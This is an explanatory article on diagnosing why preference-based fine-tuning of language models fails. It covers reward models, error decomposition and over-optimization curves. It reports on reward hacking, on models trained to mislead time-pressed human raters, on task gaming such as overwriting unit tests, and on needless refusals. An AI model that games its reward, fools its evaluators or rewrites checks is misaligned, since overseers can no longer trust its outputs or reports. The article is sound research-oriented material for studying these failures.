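# Diagnosing Why Preference-Based Fine-Tuning Fails: Reward Hacking and Other Causes

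## What preference-based fine-tuning does and where it can go wrong

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That earlier training gives the model knowledge and fluency but doesn't by itself make it follow instructions, tell the truth or decline dangerous requests. Nobody knows how to write those behaviors down as a rule, and writing ideal answers by hand is slow, but picking the better of two answers is much easier. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the comparisons. Other versions use a second AI model as the judge.

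Preference-based fine-tuning sometimes produces a model that pads its answers, flatters the user, refuses harmless requests, or argues persuasively for false claims. The cause is often reward hacking, meaning that the model found a way to score well without doing the task well. But padded answers can also come from too few comparisons, or from labelers who like long answers, and these causes need different remedies. Collecting more comparisons helps when there are too few, but if the labelers favor long answers, it only records that preference more precisely.

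### From comparisons to a trained model

A company might want a model to answer home-repair questions correctly and safely. One of its prompts might be "My kitchen tap drips. How do I fix it?"

The company first has people write good answers to many such prompts and trains the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a system that chooses what to do is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a distribution over responses to each prompt. The supervised model is the starting point for all later training and is called the reference policy.

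Next the model writes two answers to the tap question. The short one tells the user to shut off the water, unscrew the handle and replace the washer. The long one has headings, a list of tools and a confident tone, but doesn't say to shut off the water. A labeler picks one, and the company stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this kind of work on its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports example answers for about 13,000 prompts and comparisons for 33,000. Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time to produce many pairs per prompt.

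The company then trains a reward model on the stored comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score of a response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses and $r$ for the score,

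$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A gap of 1 means that labelers pick the higher-scored response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

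where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected.

Both formulas use only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to the tap question leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The scores are therefore fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this constant doesn't affect the best policy either. But a tap answer that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than an answer about roof insulation that scores 2, and the raw scores of two separately trained reward models aren't comparable. OpenAI set its zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

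The labels are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If their disagreements are random and independent, that rate implies that no model could predict a single label more than about 84% of the time. Actual reward models do worse. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra), citing systems from 2022, puts their usual best accuracy on held-out comparisons at 60 to 75%.

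In the last step the company trains the policy to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. One computes it by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from responses like those of the reference policy, and its scores deserve less trust further out. For a given reward the objective has an exact solution:

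$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So the ideal result of training is the reference policy with each response's probability raised or lowered according to its score. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the scores change the probabilities.

Nobody can compute that solution directly for a language model because it requires a sum over every possible response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) approximates it by trial and error. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token, and an update makes the better-scoring responses more likely. PPO limits the size of each update, then repeats the cycle with new responses from the updated policy. Responses sampled from the current policy are called on-policy.

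Best-of-$n$ sampling skips the training. The model writes $n$ responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that this method is as vulnerable to a flawed reward model as PPO is, because a larger $n$ makes it more likely that a flaw inflates the score of at least one response.

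Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that the score becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss that one can apply to the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

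The policy then doubles as an implicit reward model, and it has failure modes of its own that call for separate tests.

### The candidate causes

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The intended goal is the correct and safe repair advice the company wants, whether or not any score captures it. The two can diverge in several places.

Insufficient data means the company collected too few comparisons for the reward model to score answers accurately. For example, the model might have been trained on only eleven pairs of answers about plumbing, and the longer answer happened to win in eight of them. More comparisons from the same source would correct the resulting bias toward longer answers.

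Distribution shift means that the reward model has to score prompts or responses unlike those it was trained on. Suppose its training pairs contained answers of 50 to 300 words, but after some weeks of optimization the policy writes answers of 900 words. The reward model's scores for these longer answers are extrapolated from the shorter ones.

Conceptual mismatch occurs when training rewards a different concept from the one intended. Sometimes the labelers apply the wrong concept. For example, labelers who aren't plumbers and have ninety seconds to judge plumbing answers choose the one that looks thorough. In other cases, the labelers judge correctly, but the reward model learns a feature that correlated with correctness in the training pairs, such as numbered steps. Such a reward model can predict held-out preferences well while relying on a feature that isn't what makes the answers good,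 which is called a misidentified reward.

Preference labels can depart from the developer's goal. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations because those were what the team really cared about. It also acknowledges that a labeler who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted.

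Over-optimization is the stage of training when proxy reward keeps rising but performance on the intended goal falls, after a period in which both rose. The term does not specify why this happens.

### The error as a sum of three parts

Write $\hat r$ for the proxy reward and $g$ for the intended goal. Between them put two more quantities: $r_\infty$, the reward model that the same training procedure would give with unlimited comparisons from the same source, and $h$, the labelers' judgment. Then

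$$\hat r - g \;=\; (\hat r - r_\infty) \;+\; (r_\infty - h) \;+\; (h - g)$$

This equation always holds because the right-hand side adds and subtracts the same two quantities. It is useful because its three brackets (the data part, the learning part and the labeler part) have different remedies. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind shrinks the data part. Reducing the learning part requires a different reward model or different comparisons, such as pairs in which the correct answer has no numbered steps. Reducing the labeler part requires other labelers, other instructions, or more time per comparison.

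*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar sum. It separates what developers want, the ratings people give under time pressure, and the automatic score used in training. It is useful to split the step from human ratings to training score into a data part and a learning part, because more labels help with only the data part.

The subtraction makes sense only if all four quantities use the same scale. The natural choice is the Bradley-Terry scale, which measures the difference between two answers to the same prompt as the log-odds that one is preferred. Taking the difference cancels the free constant. For $h$, this is the log-odds that a labeler from the pool picks one answer over the other. For $g$, it is the log-odds that an ideal judge would do so, given unlimited time, knowledge of plumbing, and exact knowledge of what the company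 wants. Here are invented numbers for the long tap answer compared with the short one.

| Quantity | Long answer's score minus short answer's | Implied chance that the long answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal, $g$ | −1.0 | 27% |
| Labelers' judgment, $h$ | +0.2 | 55% |
| Reward model with unlimited data, $r_\infty$ | +0.5 | 62% |
| Proxy reward, $\hat r$ | +1.1 | 75% |

The proxy overrates the long answer by 2.1, of which 0.6 is the data part, 0.3 the learning part and 1.2 the labeler part. The parts can have different signs. If a shortage of data had lowered the score by 1.2, it would have cancelled the labelers' mistake, and collecting more comparisons would have made the reward less accurate.

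Distribution shift determines which answers the three brackets are evaluated on, so it has no bracket of its own. All three can be tiny on the answers in the training set and large on the answers the policy writes after optimization. If the source of comparisons sometimes produces such answers, more data will eventually fix the scores, and the problem belongs to the data part. If it never produces them, even unlimited data won't help, and the problem belongs to the learning part.

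The common scale is an idealization because real labelers differ in two ways. They disagree systematically, so a single $h$ averages over groups who may want different things. They also differ in care. Some of the models that Liu and colleagues review multiply every score gap by a reliability number for each labeler, so that a careless labeler has smaller gaps than a careful one with the same ranking. This shrinkage is an error under the identity, but a mostly harmless one, because halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$.

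### What optimization does to an error

An error of 2.1 in the proxy does no harm until a policy is optimized against it. Suppose the reference policy writes the long answer 10% of the time and the short one otherwise, ignoring all other responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exact solution to optimizing against the proxy multiplies the odds of the long answer by $e^{1.1/0.5}$, about 9. The policy then writes the long answer half the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.51 nats. If the company had been able to train on the intended goal, the share of long answers would have dropped to 1.5%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 while optimizing against the proxy raises the share to 90%, even though the reward model and its error are unchanged.

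Best-of-n sampling has the same effect without changing any weights. The proxy always ranks the long answer first, so the system returns it whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with sixteen.

This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy reward by exploiting an error in it, without a matching gain in the intended goal. It results from optimizing against any of the data, learning or labeler errors, and is not a fourth kind of error. All three contribute in the example, and removing them in turn at $\beta = 0.5$ shows how much. Unlimited data would bring the long answer down from 50% to 23%. A reward model that also captured the labelers perfectly would bring it to 14%, still worse than the 10% before training. Only fixing the labels brings it below 10%.

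*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the general version of this arithmetic, treating a learned reward as a weighted mix of true acceptability and a spurious component. Both components enter the exponential, so a small $\beta$ magnifies the spurious one too. An appendix gives a two-response example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive in training.

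A diagnosis has to answer two questions that people often conflate: whether the policy exploited an error, and which error it was. "Reward hacking" answers only the first. Showing that the proxy *could* be hacked doesn't help much, because practically every learned reward is hackable in principle. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. For example, if a robot should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one is constant or the two rank all policies alike. A diagnosis of reward hacking therefore needs evidence that the policy exploited the proxy in this particular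 training run.

Some failures don't involve exploiting errors in the reward model. If the reward model gives the bad answers low scores, the policy wasn't rewarded for producing them, so the cause is either an optimizer that didn't work properly or damage to abilities the reward never measured. InstructGPT's performance on public language benchmarks fell during PPO, and OpenAI mixed some of the original pretraining objective back in to restore it. A reward model error can also go unexploited because it affects only responses the policy never produces, or because there was too little training for the policy to start exploiting it.

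How often each kind of error is to blame in practice is an open research question, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the statisticians' survey. Lambert lists approximation error (the reward model can't fit the preferences), estimation error (it overfits the preferences it has) and optimization error in training the policy. The first two correspond roughly to the learning part and the data part of the sum. Optimization error falls outside the sum because it can spoil a policy even when the reward was fine. Lambert also warns against blaming the algorithm for choices made upstream. Some chat models of 2023 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), and users complained of "too much RLHF". Lambert attributes that balance between caution and usefulness to the developers' data guidelines, combined with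 the training methods.

### The dispute over the term

Researchers disagree about what "reward hacking" covers. Surveys use the term most broadly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies it whenever optimization shifts probability toward outputs that score high on the proxy but degrade the true objective, and notes that other authors call the same or nearly the same thing reward gaming, specification gaming or over-optimization.

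Commenters on *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a post from the research organization FAR AI, disagreed on a narrower point, which failures to call "reward hacking". One sorted RLHF failures into three kinds: the labelers rewarded the wrong thing, for instance because the model fooled them; the reward model mispredicted the labelers' judgments, as in reward hacking; or training produced a policy that pursues something other than the reward. Another replied that they would normally use "reward hacking" only for fooling the labelers. They would describe a mispredicting reward model as having poor sample efficiency, meaning it needs too many labels to learn what the labelers think.

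The argument for that preference is that an exploited reward model gets corrected if the company keeps collecting labels on fresh, on-policy responses. Labelers see the 900-word answers and reject them, and the next reward model scores them low. A fragile reward model then requires extra labels but does little other harm. Answers that fool the labelers survive the same procedure, because the fresh labels contain the same mistake. The reply in the thread was that the number of extra labels might be exponential, with a human correction needed for nearly every separate exploit. In that case the method doesn't work, and calling the problem "sample efficiency" understates it. Neither side had measurements, and the answer presumably depends on how often fresh labels arrive and how much the policy changes in between.

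Wen and colleagues found evidence that ordinary training can produce models that fool their evaluators. They used PPO to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points in question answering, where the reward model was built from general chat preferences, and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed in either. The programming reward, which was given for passing the two simplest unit tests, correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, while two humans' ratings correlated at 0.63. The reward was therefore nearly as good a proxy for a human rater as another human, so most of the problem probably lay in the human ratings themselves. Wen and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but distinguish it from exploits that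 fool only the automatic score, which they consider less harmful because a person who looks at the output can reject it.

The commenter who wanted the narrow use meant exploitation of the labeler part of the sum, while the other participant meant exploitation of the data or learning part. For diagnosis, it is more practical to use the term for all three and then say which part was exploited.

Mistakes also arise when people use "reward hacking" to mean cheating on a task set in the prompt, for example when a model overwrites the tests its code should pass. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, calls this task gaming and distinguishes it from exploiting a flawed reward during training. The two often occur together, but a model can learn to game tasks without being rewarded for it; the post cites an experiment in which training on documents *about* reward hacking was enough.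 The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the training phenomenon, which it says can't be diagnosed from behavior alone. Diagnosis requires the model, the reward it was trained on, and some idea of the reward the developers would have wanted.

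## Establishing that fine-tuning caused the failure, and how the scores moved

Diagnosis starts by comparing the fine-tuned model with the reference policy, which is the model before preference-based fine-tuning. If a fine-tuned home-repair model leaves out the instruction to shut off the water, the reference policy may have left it out just as often. In that case, training failed to fix an existing weakness, and there is no evidence yet of reward hacking.

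To test whether fine-tuning caused the failure, the company runs the fine-tuned model and the reference policy on the same prompts with the same sampling settings. It draws several responses per prompt and has one judge score them all without knowing which model wrote which. If the company tests only prompts that drew user complaints and reuses the responses users complained about, the reference policy will look better even if the two models are identical, because those responses were chosen for being bad. Drawing fresh responses from both models avoids this bias, and testing a random sample of ordinary prompts shows how common the failure is overall.

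### Did training create the failure?

Average scores can't answer this, because gains on some prompts cancel losses on others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead sort multiple-choice questions into four groups, according to whether the model answered correctly before and after training. A flip from right to wrong counts as forgetting. Some flips are luck: two models that guess at random on yes/no questions will show right-to-wrong flips on 25% of them, though neither knows anything. For questions with $k$ options and average accuracies $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$, Harmon and colleagues estimate the lucky share as

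$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}\big)$$

and subtract it. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, the formula attributes flips on 2% of the questions to luck. Repair advice has no fixed options, but comparing two batches of responses from the reference policy with each other measures the same thing directly.

Losses can also appear and disappear during training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, split the net gain into the rise from each prompt's initial success rate to its best so far, minus the fall from that best to the current rate. For one of their small Llama models, fine-tuned on programming solutions, the rise was 41.8 points and the fall was 12.4. The net gain of 29.4 points would not reveal that fall on its own. Picking each prompt's best checkpoint from noisy estimates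 exaggerates both the rise and the fall, so one should measure the chosen checkpoint again with new samples.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to separate failures that training creates from failures it merely leaves in place. They trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their rewards were automated rules and checks, not reward models learned from comparisons, so the results bear on preference-based fine-tuning only by analogy. A much larger model judged whether each response was "hacking", for instance because it refused needlessly or gave a generic answer. They defined two rates:

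$$\text{RHR} = P\big(y_{\text{RL}} \text{ is hacking}\big), \qquad \text{NRFR} = P\big(y_{\text{RL}} \text{ is hacking} \,\big|\, r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big)$$

The reward hacking rate (RHR) covers all the trained model's responses, while the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) covers only prompts where the trained model's response earned more proxy reward than the starting model's. Yao and colleagues found that NRFR was higher than RHR for both their smallest and largest models, under both a crude reward and a better one, and concluded that training actively creates failures.

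That conclusion doesn't follow from the two rates, because neither measures whether the starting model's response was also hacking. Suppose both models give useless refusals on the same 40 prompts out of 100, so training caused no failures. The trained model's refusals are slightly shorter, and the reward penalizes length, so the reward rises on 30 of those 40 prompts and on 20 others. NRFR is then 30/50, or 60%, against an RHR of 40%. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the two rates are equal by definition if the reward rises on every prompt, even when every failure is new.

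NRFR can also miss the failures that matter most. The crude reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it, but only 1.5 for answering a harmless request and −1.5 for refusing it. A policy that can't distinguish risky requests from harmless ones maximizes its expected reward by refusing whenever the estimated probability of risk is above one third. It will then refuse some harmless requests that the starting model answered. Its reward normally falls on those prompts, so NRFR leaves them out even though training caused the failures.

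The better evidence in the study comes from changing the reward while keeping the starting model and algorithm fixed. These are the hacking rates on clear-cut requests:

| Model size | Crude reward: refuse or answer | Also compares the response with a reference answer | Also checks for words describing the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
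| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The comparison with a reference answer lowered the rate at every size, so the crude reward caused at least part of the damage. The image check raised the rate again, apparently because a model could satisfy the check by naming objects in the picture. This increase is less certain because each gap is only 7 to 11 prompts out of 320, though all four gaps are in the same direction.

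A direct comparison with the starting model supports this. Under the crude reward, the judge scored the 32-billion-parameter model's response below the starting model's on 54.9% of prompts, and the average change was −0.64 on a ten-point scale. Under the reference-answer reward, the trained model scored lower on 26.4% of prompts, and the average change was +0.22. The judge's instructions identified the trained model's response and always listed it second, and either could bias the scores. But the judge had the same instructions for both rewards, so a constant bias can't explain the difference between them.

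The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the reference-answer reward changed by an average of +0.01, yet 41.7% of its responses scored worse than before. Some of these declines are ordinary variation between two responses to the same prompt. Comparing the scores of two batches of responses from the starting model would show how many.

### Following the proxy beside an independent score

If training did cause the failure, the company next looks at how the scores moved during training. It has each saved checkpoint answer the same prompts, then scores every response with both the proxy and a measure that wasn't used in training. This second score could come from experienced plumbers, a stronger AI judge from another developer or, in research, a large reward model that stands in for the labelers. The second score helps little if it shares the labelers' errors.

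*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies each step between consecutive checkpoints by the direction the scores moved. The names in the table are Abahana's.

| Proxy reward | Independent judge | Name | What the pattern suggests | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | Training is working | That the intended goal improved, since the judge may share the proxy's errors |
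| Up | Down | Reward hacking | The policy is exploiting an error in the proxy | Which error it is, or that the judge is right |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | The optimizer is failing, or training damaged the model | That the reward is sound |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | The proxy penalizes something the judge values | That the labelers would side with the judge |
| No change | No change | Conservative stagnation | Too little training, or too strong a KL penalty | That the reward would withstand more optimization |
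| Any | Two judges move in opposite directions | Evaluator gaming | The verdict depends on the choice of judge | That the policy learned to fool either one |

The label "evaluator gaming" in the last row can be misleading, since scores from two noisy judges will sometimes move in opposite directions without any gaming. The table also omits the starting scores. If a policy found its exploit before the first saved checkpoint, its scores may stay flat afterwards, with a high proxy reward and a low judge score. In robotics, *SOLE-R1* (2026) sorts failures by score levels instead. It counts high perceived success with low true success as reward hacking, and takes low values of both as a sign that the reward is too flat or noisy to learn from.

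Changes in a judge's scores have one advantage over their levels because a fixed bias doesn't affect them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring a policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a divergence between the two curves. If a judge always scores one point too high, its curve is just one point higher throughout. But many biases aren't fixed. A judge that favors long responses will overrate the policy more as its responses grow, so its curve can rise even if the responses get no better.

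Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the two scores in a larger experiment. An AI verifier checked medical and science answers against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Three frontier models from different companies checked the same answers against the same list, but only for evaluation. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the percentage that all three evaluators rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier, that percentage rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

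Looking only at new credits is a good way to remove errors that predate training, but it also selects for flicker, meaning credits that come and go because the verifier is inconsistent. Once real improvement slows, flicker makes up more of the new credits, so the rejected share can rise without any new exploitation. Other evidence also supports the weak-verifier result. The training reward kept climbing while the evaluators' reward leveled off, and on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the medical model lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450.

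The evaluators' instructions mattered as much as their quality. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the three evaluators favored the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the list of criteria, but favored the starting model on 78.4% without it. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. A company that switched to stronger judges but kept its criteria would have classified this run as "stable alignment".

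### Do the counts show reward hacking?

Abahana applied the directional table to policies roughly as large as GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The runs covered 12 settings, including PPO and DPO with different KL penalties and a version of PPO that penalizes responses whose reward is uncertain. Matching 64 prompts across checkpoints gave 1,920 transitions. Two AI judges each scored every response once for helpfulness, from 1 to 10, and the main categories were based on the direction in which the first judge's score changed.

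"Aggressive" PPO, which had no KL penalty, showed the highest rate of reward hacking, at 14.45% of transitions. With the uncertainty penalty, the rate was about 11%, but the confidence intervals for the reduction include zero. In 3 of the 12 settings, reward hacking showed up on individual prompts but not in the checkpoint averages. For example, between steps 600 and 1,000 of aggressive PPO, the average proxy reward fell and the average judge score rose, but on 12 of the 64 prompts the proxy reward rose and the judge score fell.

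Scores that move at random also produce transitions with the proxy up and the judge down. The question is whether there were more than chance would produce. The following calculation uses Abahana's counts but is not from the paper. Of the 256 transitions under aggressive PPO, 120 had a change in both scores:

| | Judge up | Judge down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy up | 26 | 37 | 63 |
| Proxy down | 30 | 27 | 57 |
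| Total | 56 | 64 | 120 |

If the two directions were unrelated, the expected number in the hacking cell would be $63 \times 64 / 120 = 33.6$. The observed 37 exceeds that by 3.4, and with these margins every other cell is off by 3.4 too. The chi-square statistic is therefore

$$\chi^2 = 3.4^2\left(\frac{1}{29.4}+\frac{1}{33.6}+\frac{1}{26.6}+\frac{1}{30.4}\right) \approx 1.6$$

If the two scores were unrelated, a value at least this large would occur about one time in five. The value is below the usual significance threshold of 3.84, so the 37 transitions are weak evidence that the proxy and judge scores moved in opposite directions.

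Pooling all 12 settings gives 127 hacking transitions, where chance predicts about 115. The chi-square of 5.6 would pass the significance threshold if the transitions were independent, but they aren't. Each prompt appears in up to 30 transitions, and neighboring transitions share a checkpoint, so one judge score that is too low by chance can produce a fall and then a rise. Resampling whole prompts instead of single transitions would give more accurate error bars.

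The pooled counts also suggest that aggressive PPO's hacking rate was high largely because it changed more responses in every direction. Both scores changed in 47% of its transitions, compared with 20% in the other settings. Among those transitions, the hacking share was only slightly higher under aggressive PPO, at 31% compared with 27% elsewhere.

None of this shows that the proxy was useful. A useful proxy would move with the judge most of the time, but this one did so in only 53 of 120 cases. The reward model may have captured little of what the judge scored highly, or the judge's scores may have been too noisy to show what it had captured. There is also little sign that the policy was optimizing the proxy, which rose 63 times and fell 57.

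The same doubt applies to the failures that averages hid, since random movement puts some prompts in the hacking cell whatever the average does. Abahana reports that hacking transitions cluster on certain prompts, which counts somewhat against pure noise, although prompts whose responses change often will collect more transitions of every kind. The responses themselves are more convincing evidence. In one real failure, a reasonable answer about tax software turned into advice about the nonexistent "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the two judges' scores dropped from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4. It remains uncertain whether such cases outnumber those produced by random movement.

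### Noise in AI judges

A one-point drop in score may be noise, though a four-point drop is unlikely to be. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses 50 times each. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a 1–10 scale, so a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. A transition is the difference between two scores, so its margin is wider, at $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.60$, or about ±1.7 points. Averaging three scores of each response reduces that margin to just under one point, and reducing it to half a point takes about eleven scores of each.

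Judges are no steadier when they choose the better of two responses. In Yagubyan's tests, a single verdict differed from the judge's own majority verdict 13.6% of the time. The majority needed 11 repeats on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, and for the closest pairs even 50 weren't enough. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the judge always picks its most probable next word, cut the disagreement to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other, but it doesn't make the verdict more correct. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still reversed or altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

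Noise of this size also affects the choice of checkpoint. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight successive outputs for each of 39 tables, rating each output three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs, but the top-scoring outputs were the same all three times for only 41% of the tables.

Averages over many prompts are steadier. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 responses per task ten times. The averages were stable enough to separate good models from bad ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. Neighboring checkpoints of one training run may well differ by less than that.

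These figures may not hold for another set of responses. Yagubyan used pairs of good answers that averaged above 9 out of 10, and a judge may be more or less consistent on the broken prose of a GPT-2-scale model. Reliability coefficients borrowed from educational testing transfer even less well. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge with a coefficient of 0.52. A scorer that made no errors would have received the same value, because the coefficient mostly reflected which responses were in the set.

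Abahana's data give a rough estimate of the noise in the second judge's scores. In 748 transitions, neither the proxy score nor the first judge's score changed, presumably because the model had written the same response twice. The second judge's score still changed by 0.17 points on average, all of which is noise if the responses were identical.

A company can measure the noise by scoring one checkpoint twice. It draws two batches of responses to the same prompts, scores each batch in separate judge calls, and counts how many prompts seem to move into each cell of the table. No training happened between the batches, so every movement is a false alarm. The minimum effect size is the smallest change in score that keeps false alarms rare, say below 5%, and the company should set it before looking at the real checkpoints.

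Abahana tried requiring a minimum change of up to 0.2 points, which reduced the hacking transitions from 127 to 86 and left none among the checkpoint averages. But individual judge scores in the published examples are whole or half numbers, so a threshold of 0.2 excludes small changes in the proxy score but no changes in a judge's score. If single scores are as noisy as Yagubyan's, the threshold for the judge would have to be nearly two points.

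## Measuring over-optimization with a simulated labeler

To avoid noisy judges, researchers can use a reward model as the labeler. It gives a response the same score every time and can score every checkpoint cheaply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the experiment that later studies have copied. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and measured how the large model's score changed as they optimized a policy against the smaller models.

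### The gold-model design

The experiment has five steps:

1. Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. They called it the gold reward model, and its score counts as the true quality of a response.
2. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher. A tenth of the pairs served only for validation.
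3. Proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from these labels, as they would from human ones.
4. Best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO optimized a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time.
5. The gold model scored the policy's responses. These scores had no influence on the optimization.

The team shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

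The labeler and the goal are the same model here, so the labeler part of the error is zero. Any gap between proxy and gold must come from the data part or the learning part, and varying the number of comparisons helps separate those two.

Results on a single prompt are too erratic to show much. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The answer it scored highest out of 100 was about a tornado. That answer's proxy score was much higher, but its gold score was −0.34. The gold score averaged over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

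### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. They found that these two forms fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimization erodes them. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the training objective.) The team chose the best-of-$n$ form after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and then found that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

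Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for some proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which is 4 nats, with a gold score of 1. To turn that into a number of samples, one uses the standard formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives $n \approx 147$. A company that picked the best of 22,000 responses would do worse than one that picked the best of 147, and at $d = 4$ the whole gain would be gone.

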